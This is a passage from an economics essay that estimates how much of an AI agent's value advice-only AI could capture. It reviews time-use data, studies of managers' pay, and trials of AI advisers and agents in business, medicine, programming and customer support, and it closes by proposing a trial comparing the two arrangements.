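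Software development is the occupation where agents could add most. If an agent could do everything except the 12% of the week spent on meetings and communication, output per hour could rise 8.3 times. Advice that removed 31% of the work would achieve only about 6% of that gain in output and save 35% of the hours an agent would save. If advice could remove 60% of the work, as the wide definition of coding might allow, those shares would rise to 20% and 68%. An agent would still have trouble with mentoring and some other activities, so 8.3 is an upper limit.

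Kumar and colleagues also asked developers about their ideal week, in which coding would take about 20% of the time and design 15%. Advice that speeds up coding and design would reduce the time developers spend on work they want to do more of, unless they used the time saved to take on more projects. They wanted to spend less time on support tickets and compliance, where an agent might help more.

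The ceilings also assume that people keep doing every activity in the same proportions. But a professor who finishes each study in half the time can spend the time saved on more research without also teaching more students. The limit on research output is therefore closer to the limit for a single project than to the limit for the professor's whole week.

### Short decisions and long consequences

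A larger problem is that these ceilings give every hour equal value. Suppose a surgeon considers operating on 100 patients, taking 15 minutes to decide on each one and three hours to operate. Deciding takes 25 hours and operating takes 300. Instant advice would save at most 25 hours, which would raise the number of patients treated per hour by 8%.

Suppose the surgeon would have operated on all 100 people, but advice shows that 20 of them wouldn't benefit. The surgeon still spends 15 minutes on each decision but saves 60 hours of operating, more than twice the time all the decisions took, and 20 people avoid pointless surgery. In the time record, the only sign of this would be a rise in judgment's share of the surgeon's work from about 8% to 9%, because there were fewer operations.

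The chief executives' diaries contain a similar case. Mergers and acquisitions took 4% of their time, or two and a half hours a week, so removing those hours would raise output per hour by about 4%. But one bad acquisition can cost a large company billions of dollars. The value of advice on an acquisition, like the value of information, depends on how much the company is committing, which time diaries don't record.

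Execution can also have consequences out of proportion to the time it takes. A surgeon can cut an artery by mistake in less than a second. Time records therefore can't settle the dispute in the defenders' favor either. They are most useful for work whose stakes vary little from hour to hour, such as answering routine support tickets.

### What employers pay for

Pay is another possible test of whether judgment is scarce, but professors' salaries don't show how much universities pay for thinking alone. A professor gets one salary for thinking, teaching, raising money and running a group. In the US, that salary averages about $150,000 a year, according to *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023). This is near the 90th percentile of US incomes.

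Studies of managers come closer, because a manager's work reaches customers mostly through other people. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) used daily output records from 2006 to 2010 for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large US service company. The workers all handled customer transactions on a computer, in teams of about nine. Workers changed bosses several times, so the paper could compare the same person's output under different bosses.

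Lazear and colleagues found that replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by more than adding one worker to a nine-person team would have. They estimated that the average boss is worth about 1.75 average workers, which is in line with the company's report that bosses earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers.

The 1.75 figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on an assumption. The company had no teams without bosses to compare, so the researchers assumed that a boss near the bottom of the range was worth as much as a worker near the top. On that assumption, the average boss adds 18 transactions an hour to a team that handles about 100. A different assumption would change the figure, which might then no longer match pay.

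These bosses also mostly taught and motivated workers. They did little of what defenders mean by judgment, since for the most part they didn't hire workers or assign their tasks. An advice-only system could teach, so the result suggests that good advice can be worth more than an additional worker. But Lazear and colleagues had no evidence on how much of the effect came from teaching rather than motivation. About a quarter of a boss's effect remained a year after the worker had moved on, as one would expect if some of it was skill the worker kept. Even with an excellent boss, somebody still had to serve each customer, so the gains were far smaller than the tenfold improvements that a better choice of drug can bring.

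Bandiera and colleagues looked for similar effects among executives, using the diaries to place them on a scale between two styles. "Managers" visit plants and meet production staff or suppliers one at a time, while "leaders" bring senior people from several departments together. A firm whose head was one standard deviation closer to the leader style had 7% higher sales from the same labor and capital. After a firm appointed a leader, its productivity rose gradually, and the difference took three years to appear.

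Bandiera and colleagues concluded that some firms do better with a manager than with a leader, and that about 17% of firms had the wrong type for their needs. They couldn't separate the effects of what executives did from those of traits such as charisma. Much of the leader style consists of getting people to agree on a direction, and it is unclear how far an AI's advice could replace that.

Pay is also limited evidence for the defenders because it reflects what is scarce now. A surgeon's income depends partly on licensing rules and years of training, and it covers steady hands as well as good decisions. Even if employers pay a premium for judgment today, it could shrink once AI supplies judgment cheaply. In Ide and Talamàs's model, free advice cuts the income of the most knowledgeable person by about a fifth. If the same happened to surgeons, hospitals might end up paying them mainly to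 operate.

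## Experiments in which people received AI advice and had to act on it

Several research teams have given some people an AI adviser and compared their results with those of similar people without one. The difference is V₁ − V₀, the gain from advice. These trials show what people do with better advice, which time diaries and salaries can't. They had no agent to compare with, so they can't give a value for s on their own. But they give an idea of how much good advice people turn into good results, and what goes wrong with the rest.

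Advice can lose its value at three steps. The person and the AI may misunderstand each other. The person may understand the advice but ignore it or follow the wrong part of it. Or the person may choose well but fail to carry out the choice. The probabilities of success multiply, as in O-ring production. If an adviser is right 95% of the time and each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the person gets a good result from correct advice in only 49% of all cases.

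Critics of advice-only AI predict that most of the loss will come at the third step. Losses at the first two steps are failures of judgment or communication, which a better adviser might reduce without being allowed to act.

### Understanding the advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two invented medical situations each, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

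The models nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full written scenario. People using the same models usually didn't:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | about 69% |
| The participant names one at the end | under 34.5% |

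About 26 percentage points disappeared before a relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

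The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell which suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

People without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users. On the more practical question of what to do next, all the groups did about equally well, choosing correctly 43% of the time. The models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time, so flawless communication between users and models would have added about 13 percentage points.

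The 94.9% figure overstates what the models could have done for a real patient, because doctors had already written down the relevant facts. An agent would still have to get those facts from the patient, so limiting AI to advice doesn't explain this part of the loss. The participants weren't really ill, and the experiment ended when they decided what to do, so none of them had to get to a hospital.

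Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem of choosing. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Choosing among suggestions

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues in *Management Science*, describes an experiment in Kenya that measured profit instead of answers to test questions. The researchers gave 322 small-business owners an AI adviser, while another 318 owners received links to ordinary business guides. The adviser, GPT-4 on WhatsApp, answered each business question with three to five suggestions but couldn't carry any of them out. The owners' businesses included poultry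 farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. Before the trial, their profits averaged about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $120) a month.

In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues found that the AI adviser had no detectable average effect on an index of revenue and profit. They estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The adviser worsened performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, but may have improved it by over 15% for those above the median. The researchers had planned this comparison before they saw the results. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correction for multiple tests.

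Bad choices seem to have cancelled about half the benefit. In the working paper, the estimated effect was −0.09 standard deviations for the weaker half of owners and +0.19 for the stronger half. If the weaker owners had ignored the adviser completely, the average gain would have been about 0.095 standard deviations instead of 0.05.

The weaker and stronger halves of the business owners asked similar numbers of questions about similar topics and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a computer model to tell the two halves apart, and it did no better than chance, whether it used the owners' questions or the answers they received. The two halves also appeared equally likely to change their businesses because of the advice.

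Stronger and weaker owners differed in which advice they acted on. Among the weaker owners, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, compared with about 53% of those with it. The adviser caused no such increase among stronger owners, who tended to make changes that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

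This result partly supports the defenders' view of work. The owners found the time to act on advice, and their profits depended on what they chose to do. But defenders also expect AI to supply good judgment where it is scarce, and in this trial the owners needed good judgment of their own to benefit from the AI.

A better adviser might have required less judgment from the owners, who received about 24 suggestions each on average. Suppose half the suggestions would raise profit by 15% and the other half would cut it by 10%. An owner who acts on one at random gains 2.5% on average, one who chooses well gains 15%, and one who chooses badly loses 10%. If the adviser had enough information about each business to leave out the bad suggestions, every owner would gain 15%, even though the adviser still only gave advice.

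Letting the same AI act would not have solved this problem, because an agent also has to choose what to do. The same article mentions that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business, and the model sold items at a loss and gave products away.

The explanation based on choice is less certain than the profit figures. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking for help with harder tasks, but they dropped this explanation after analysing the messages more fully. The estimated gap between the stronger and weaker halves also shrank, from 0.27 standard deviations in the working paper to just over 0.20 in the journal article. Stronger owners may have had more money as well as better judgment, and an owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, whereas anyone can cut prices.

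The trial may also have been too short to detect some gains. The study ran for more than five months, from May to November 2023, but the surveys conducted after owners received the adviser cover only about two months. Advertising and price cuts may cost money immediately but bring in customers later.

### Carrying out the advice

Health care has more steps between a good suggestion and a good result. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi, Njeri, who found signs of a heart defect in an infant with the help of an AI tool that double-checks her work. She heard an unusual whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and prescribed medication. The child may also need surgery. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. The advice may have changed the child's life, but only because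 a clinician, a specialist and perhaps a surgeon were there to act on it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this tool in a randomized trial at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and see patients without a doctor. Half of the officers had the tool, which used GPT-4o to read their typed notes and produce advice automatically. The officers didn't have to think of a question or describe the case separately, which should have prevented many of the misunderstandings in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

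The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are hard to compare because the researchers randomly assigned officers, not patients, and some clinics had many more patients in one group than the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have had no effect.

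Even perfect advice could not have helped many of these patients in the two weeks the trial measured, because 98% of them avoided treatment failure without it. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the best estimate is right, each avoided failure cost about $8, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

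The tool may have paid for itself even if it didn't prevent any failures. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, almost four times the cost of running the model. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The tool had a clearer effect on officers' written decisions. When experts reviewed 2,000 patient records, the odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool, as were the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate. An earlier study of 40,000 visits at Penda clinics also found fewer errors with an almost identical tool. However, good notes don't guarantee good treatment, and an officer might write fuller notes partly because the AI reads them.

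Some of the value was lost because officers did not always follow the advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged 92% of its advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision justified in only 28% of the cases.

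Those percentages probably reflect both whether people chose to follow the advice and whether they could. An officer who follows half of an alert may disagree with the rest, or may be unable to do it, for example because the patient can't afford a test. Better explanations might help with disagreement, but critics would expect the practical obstacles to remain however good the advice becomes.

Other results from the trial suggest that execution was often the bottleneck. Clinics tested only 5% to 6% of the people officers had identified as at risk of diabetes. Among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% started treatment when the officer had the tool and 24% when the officer didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the delay in treatment may be sensible, since clinicians often want a second reading before they prescribe a drug. But if a clinic tests so few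 of the people at risk of diabetes, finding more of them will do little good until it can do more tests. Advice about which people to test first would be more useful.

Execution can also fail because people lack practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with the models had completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not significant, but only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

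This result counts against the idea that AI advice can quickly turn anyone into a skilled worker. The same difficulty would slow the economy Davidson and Hadshar describe, in which office workers move into physical jobs and follow instructions from AI. It is less of a problem for defenders who have in mind a firm that already employs trained technicians and needs to decide what they should work on.

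### When the advice is most of the work

People lose less of the value of advice when they can use it almost as it stands. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business software company. An assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies during customer chats, and the workers could send, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

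Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and that those who followed its suggestions more closely gained more. Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

Workers also learned from the advice. When the software broke down and stopped making suggestions, they still did better than they had before the company introduced it, and the improvement was larger for those who had used it longer. If advice builds skill in this way, some of its value remains when the adviser is unavailable, and a trial that lasts a few weeks will miss part of the gain.

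Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI in Action*) ran a randomized trial of a similar assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's support workers handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries on the shopping site Taobao, often in several chats at once. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, but only at the start of each chat. Workers then had to resolve the problem and confirm the result themselves.

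Workers with the assistant finished chats faster and got better customer ratings. They also replied faster in the later stages of a chat, when the assistant no longer made suggestions. Yet customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. As in the Penda trial, the advice had a clearer effect on how people did the work than on the outcome the work was meant to produce.

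The gain in speed is still worth money to Alibaba, which was handling about 400,000 requests for these chats a day. But it is mostly the kind of gain Amdahl's law describes, where the same problems are solved in less time. These two studies therefore provide little evidence about the much larger gains that defenders expect from choosing better projects.

### Who gains most from advice

Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that the least knowledgeable people gain most from advice, and the results of the customer support studies fit this prediction. At the software company, less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more issues per hour with the assistant. Workers with two months' experience did as well with it as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

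Among the top fifth of workers at Alibaba, those with the assistant got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that these workers spent more time away from each chat, probably attending to other customers, and took longer to reply. They don't seem to have trusted the AI too much, since they used it less than other workers and were more skeptical of it. Managers could try to prevent these worse results by limiting how many chats a worker handles at once or by not giving the assistant to their best staff.

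In the Kenyan trial, the pattern was the opposite: stronger owners gained and weaker ones lost. Otis and colleagues suggest this is because running a business is a much less well-defined task than answering a customer. In a narrow task, most suggestions are about equally good, so a weak worker can follow all of them and do nearly as well as the AI. An expert who is right more often than the AI would do worse by copying it. In an open-ended task, there are many good and bad suggestions, so the benefit goes to people who can tell which are good.

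*Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They did not want to hire more people, and their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower. Here too, revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms.

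The gap between 12% more tasks and 90% more revenue suggests that the information helped firms choose more valuable work or do it better, instead of just doing more of it, as defenders would hope. But the information was about how to use AI and didn't come from an AI adviser. Some of the new uses may also have let AI do work that employees would otherwise have done, in which case part of the gain came from AI's actions.

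If high-value decisions resemble running a business more than handling a refund, AI advice may be worth most to people who already have good judgment. Their judgment would then become more valuable, the opposite of what happens to experts in Ide and Talamàs's model. An economy relying on advice-only AI could still gain a lot, but the gain would depend on how many important decisions were made by people who could use the advice well.

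### Would newer models give better results?

Most of these trials used models that are well behind those of late 2026. GPT-4, which advised the Kenyan business owners, came out in March 2023. The software company's assistant was older, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a first draft of their results by April 2023. The clinicians at Penda and some participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment used GPT-4o, from 2024. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra, the model in the physics test, dates from the second half of 2026.

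Models' medical ability had already improved greatly by 2025. OpenAI reports that performance on HealthBench, its test of how well models answer health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. A current model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that confused Bean and colleagues' participants, and it might ask for missing symptoms instead of guessing. With access to a business's accounts, it might also be better at telling an owner which of 24 suggestions to ignore.

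Better models are less likely to reduce the third kind of loss. They can't pay for a patient's diabetes test, and they can give a novice clearer instructions but not practice. As models improve, execution should therefore account for a growing share of any value still lost, as critics predict. But the total loss could shrink at the same time, and in the Kenyan trial most of the loss seemed to come from choosing.

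People may also ignore a good adviser they like. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom could win £97 and had to decide in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant, or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they did with the money.

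That result doesn't show that advice from newer models is useless. How much to give to charity depends mainly on a person's values, and the advice may have given participants no reason to change their minds. A patient with a dangerous headache or a shop owner about to cut prices has much more to learn from a good adviser. Researchers could find out how much of the loss newer models would remove by repeating the Kenyan and Penda trials with a model from late 2026 and measuring the same profits and treatment failures.

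## Experiments that compare giving advice with doing the work

An experiment that estimates s has to vary who does the work, which trials of advice alone don't do. Few experiments vary this, and the most informative one about profits used human advisers and workers instead of AI.

### Consultants and specialists in Nigeria

Anderson and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, ran a randomized trial with 753 firms in Lagos and Abuja. The firms had 2 to 15 workers and made an average profit of about $1,000 a month. Each firm had an equal chance of joining one of five groups:

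| Group | What the firm received | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours of online lessons and 12 days of classes for the owner | $2,000 |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice over six to nine months | $4,000 |
| Insourcing | Help with hiring a full-time marketing or accounting worker, and a temporary wage subsidy | about $2,000 |
| Outsourcing | A temporary subsidy for a marketing or accounting professional, who typically worked one day a week | about $2,000 |
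| Control | Nothing | none |

VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) explains that trainers and consultants mostly tell owners how to do things themselves, whereas the specialists did the work.

After two years, training had no detectable effect on how the firms operated. Insourcing and outsourcing raised by 8 to 10 percentage points the share of recommended marketing practices that firms used. Consulting helped relatively more with accounting and finance, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab.

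Both consulting and outsourcing raised sales, profits and employment. McKenzie's account of the trial for the World Bank, *Teach a man to fish and maybe he’ll catch something*, reports a gain from outsourcing of $98 a month, about a tenth of the firms' original profit. At that rate, the program pays for itself in under two years. The effect of insourcing was too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the effects of consulting or outsourcing. Anderson and McKenzie concluded that specialists did at least as well as consultants at half the cost.

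Critics of advice-only AI can point out that owners often don't act on what they learn. McKenzie estimates that an owner who takes a typical course covering 20 new practices adopts one of them. Many of the practices were also easy to think of. For example, the share of firms with a business Facebook page rose by 20 to 23 percentage points, but most of these owners presumably already knew that such pages exist and needed someone to set one up.

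Defenders can reply that 88 hours of advice did raise profits, and that the trial didn't show a larger gain from having a specialist do the work. But the trial had only about 150 firms in each group instead of the planned 400, which was too small to rule out a large difference either way.

The cost advantage of specialists probably won't carry over to AI. The consultants cost about $45 an hour, while an AI can give an hour of advice for far less. If advice and action both cost very little, the choice between them depends on how much each raises profits, and this trial couldn't settle that.

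The groups also differed in how much help they received. A specialist who comes one day a week for nine months works about 39 days, compared with 11 for the consultant. Marketing specialists also helped firms learn what customers wanted and choose new products, so outsourcing supplied judgment as well as execution. An AI agent would also supply both, but it couldn't visit the shop.

The consultants in Nigeria began with a visit, whereas the AI adviser in Kenya had only the information that owners typed. This may help explain why the consultants raised profits while the AI had no detectable average effect. However, the Nigerian firms were also much larger, and almost all of their owners had some higher education.

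Another result from Nigeria weakens the claim that firms can easily find people to carry out good advice. In a follow-up experiment, Anderson and McKenzie found that owners knew little about the specialists they could hire and preferred those with better quality ratings. But VoxDev reports that this information alone did not lead firms to start hiring them.

### Suggesting code and running it

Programming is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have compared an AI that suggests with one that acts. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to solve programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, which they already used every week, and with OpenHands, an agent that was new to them. Copilot wrote code and answered questions, but the students had to run the code themselves. OpenHands could edit files, run programs and browse the web. Each student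 spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order.

Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Including the agent's own working time, the total with the agent was 27.9 minutes, so students would finish no sooner than with Copilot, and the saving is useful only to someone who has other work to do while the agent runs.

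The experiment had no group without AI, but the results give a rough upper limit for s. If none of the students could have solved any task alone, s would be 25/60, or 42%. If they could have solved 10% of the tasks alone, s would be 30%. Because the experiment had only 20 students, the true limit could be well above or below 42%.

Both tools wrote most of the first draft of the code, and the agent's advantage came largely from the steps that followed. With Copilot, students had to install the right software before they could run anything, which took one of them about eight minutes. Then they had to run the program, copy any error message into the chat, and try again. As in Demirer and colleagues' model, these human steps broke up a chain that the AI could otherwise have completed. An AI that could run code on an isolated computer would avoid many of these interruptions, but it couldn't have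 done the data-analysis tasks, which required collecting data from the web. Students solved those tasks only with the agent.

Part of the gap may have come from differences between the models rather than from permission to act. Students using Copilot could choose among several models, while the agent always used Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Chen and colleagues considered the models similarly capable.

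More than half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, which can matter when nobody grades the answers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the task and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't establish that delegating caused the errors. But it suggests that counting finished tasks would overstate V₂, the value of work done with an agent.

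Larger software trials mostly compare developers who have AI with developers who don't, so they don't test AI that gives advice against AI that does the work. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reviews the best-known trials. Their results range from a 26% increase in completed tasks among 4,867 developers to a 19% increase in the time that 16 experienced developers needed.

### Two separate trials at Alibaba

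Alibaba has tested advice and action in separate experiments. Ni and colleagues' trial measured the gain from suggestions to the company's customer-support workers. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that handled customers' chats itself. In August 2024, they randomly assigned 647 workers to handle every chat themselves or to supervise the agent on standardized problems and handle the rest. Supervisors took over when the agent got stuck or the customer became upset. The agent was suited to fewer than a tenth of all chats.

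The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chats it handled. Workers who took over because the agent couldn't solve a problem generally kept quality up. They did worse when the customer was already frustrated, partly because they took over late and then put in less effort.

The agent also improved the chats that its supervisors handled themselves. The supervisors had less other work, so they switched away from those customers less often. A trial that measured only the agent's own chats would miss this benefit.

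In Ni and colleagues' trial, advice also made workers faster, but it improved their ratings, so advice looks better than this early agent for customer satisfaction. The two results can't be used to calculate s, because the trials covered different chats, used different AI systems and counted repeat contacts over different periods (seven days in Wang and colleagues' trial, three in Ni and colleagues'). Neither trial measured how much money the changes were worth to Alibaba.

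### One model in three roles

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the comparison that s requires by using the same model for advice and action and measuring the result in earnings. In the experiment, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had colored chips and knew privately what each color was worth to them, so trades could make both sides richer. Players earned an average bonus of $4.50.

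Every group played three games, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a different role each time. The "advisor" recommended a move, the "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and the "delegate" moved without asking for approval. On any turn, players could choose not to use the AI. Results without AI came from an earlier study in which 72 groups achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gain from trade.

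| Role of the AI | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 4.0 |
| Coach | +2.6 | 4.0 |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 4.0 |

Taken at face value, these figures put s at 0.6/8.4, or about 7%. But the standard errors are so large that the advisor's true effect could plausibly be as big as the delegate's estimated effect. When Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three roles, the p-value for the delegate's gain rose from 0.03 to 0.10, so the gain was no longer statistically significant.

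The paper attributes the gap between the advisor and the delegate to a "human filter". Players asked the advisor for help with 55% of their offers and changed its suggestion about 30% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

The trading records fit this explanation poorly. Offers made with the advisor led to 158 trades and offers made by the delegate led to 160, with almost the same average gain per trade. Nearly nine-tenths of the extra gain in the delegate games came from trades that people had proposed by hand. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the whole market, but acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand. The estimate for the delegate games is also higher than the 59.5% that the AI achieved when it played every position in simulations, even though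 people made about half of the offers in those games. Chance may therefore account for some of the 8.4 points.

The time limit also favored the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took about 11 seconds to respond. Players with the advisor had to read and judge its suggestion in the remaining time, while the delegate made the move itself. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor for another game, compared with only 19% for the delegate.

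As in chess, even a large and certain gap would provide little evidence about execution, because making a trade takes only a few clicks. If advice leads to worse results, it must be because players change it, ignore it, or run out of time.

### Advised people compared with AI alone

Many more experiments compare people who receive AI advice with an AI that decides alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

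People with AI usually did better than people without it, as Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* points out. So the advice usually had some value, but people often failed to get all of it. They tended to lose value when making decisions and did better at creative tasks, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2024). The marketing site Martech Zone, among others, misreports the overall result, writing that the combination did worse than "either working alone".

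An experiment with radiologists shows how good advice can fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. The radiologists sometimes also saw the patient's medical history. The researchers judged each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

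The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. They moved their answers toward the AI's and took 4% longer. The estimates improved their answers when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made them worse when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and treated it as independent of their own judgment even though both came from the same image. Suppose a condition starts out 50% likely, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes it 70% likely. The AI also gives 70%, based on the same shadow. If the radiologist counts the two as separate evidence, the estimate rises to 84%, even though the AI added no new information.

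The radiologists knew useful things that the AI didn't. Medical histories made them more accurate, and a statistical formula that combined their opinions with the AI's would have beaten 86% of them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate, because radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own opinions badly. If they learned to use the estimates properly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

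Later work suggests that combining answers from people and AI may be more promising than training the right people. Yu and colleagues reanalyzed the radiology data in 2024 and couldn't predict from radiologists' experience or skill which of them AI would help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which pooling the answers of people and AI systems gave better results than either achieved alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

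### Deciding and acting are different

These medical studies test human judgment and provide almost no evidence about human execution. When the AI read X-rays "alone", its estimate counted as the diagnosis, but it didn't order another scan or treat a patient. A hospital could get the same diagnoses from advice-only AI by telling staff to record the AI's answer whenever its confidence is high.

People often confuse the two because they use the word "delegation" for both. Agarwal and colleagues delegate a case to the AI by accepting its diagnosis, while a programmer delegates a task to an agent by letting it change files. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) draws the distinction clearly: handing over a whole task differs from taking advice because the system may also plan and carry out actions. There are four possible arrangements:

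| | A person carries out the choice | AI carries out the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **A person chooses** | Ordinary use of advice | An agent that asks for approval |
| **AI chooses** | A person follows the AI's decision | An agent that acts alone |

The radiology experiment compares ordinary use of advice with following the AI's decision. The trading game compares ordinary use of advice with an agent that acts alone, so it changes both who chooses and who acts. To measure how much human execution limits the value of advice, researchers would have to compare ordinary use of advice with an agent that asks for approval before acting.

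If most of the loss comes from bad human choices, people could avoid it by following the AI's decisions without letting it act, but they would then give up much of the human judgment that was supposed to make advice-only AI safe. If most of the loss comes from execution, following the AI more closely wouldn't help.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments compares what people earn from real work with a model as an adviser, with the same model as an agent, and with neither. Such a trial could use small firms, as the experiments in Nigeria and Kenya did. One group would receive no AI from the researchers. A second would receive a model that could read the firm's accounts, messages and stock records and recommend what to do. A third would receive the same model, with access to the same records and permission to carry out its recommendations.

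The adviser needs the same access to records as the agent. Otherwise, the agent might do better only because it had more information. The owner should also approve the agent's plans, so that the two groups differ mainly in who carries out a decision. In a fourth group, the agent could act without approval, to measure separately the effect of requiring human approval.

The main outcome would be profit over at least a year, minus the cost of the AI and of any mistakes. Researchers would also need to record the owner's hours, because a firm benefits if its profit stays the same while the owner works ten fewer hours a week. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends measuring both whether an agent's work is useful and how much effort people spend specifying, supervising, correcting and integrating it.

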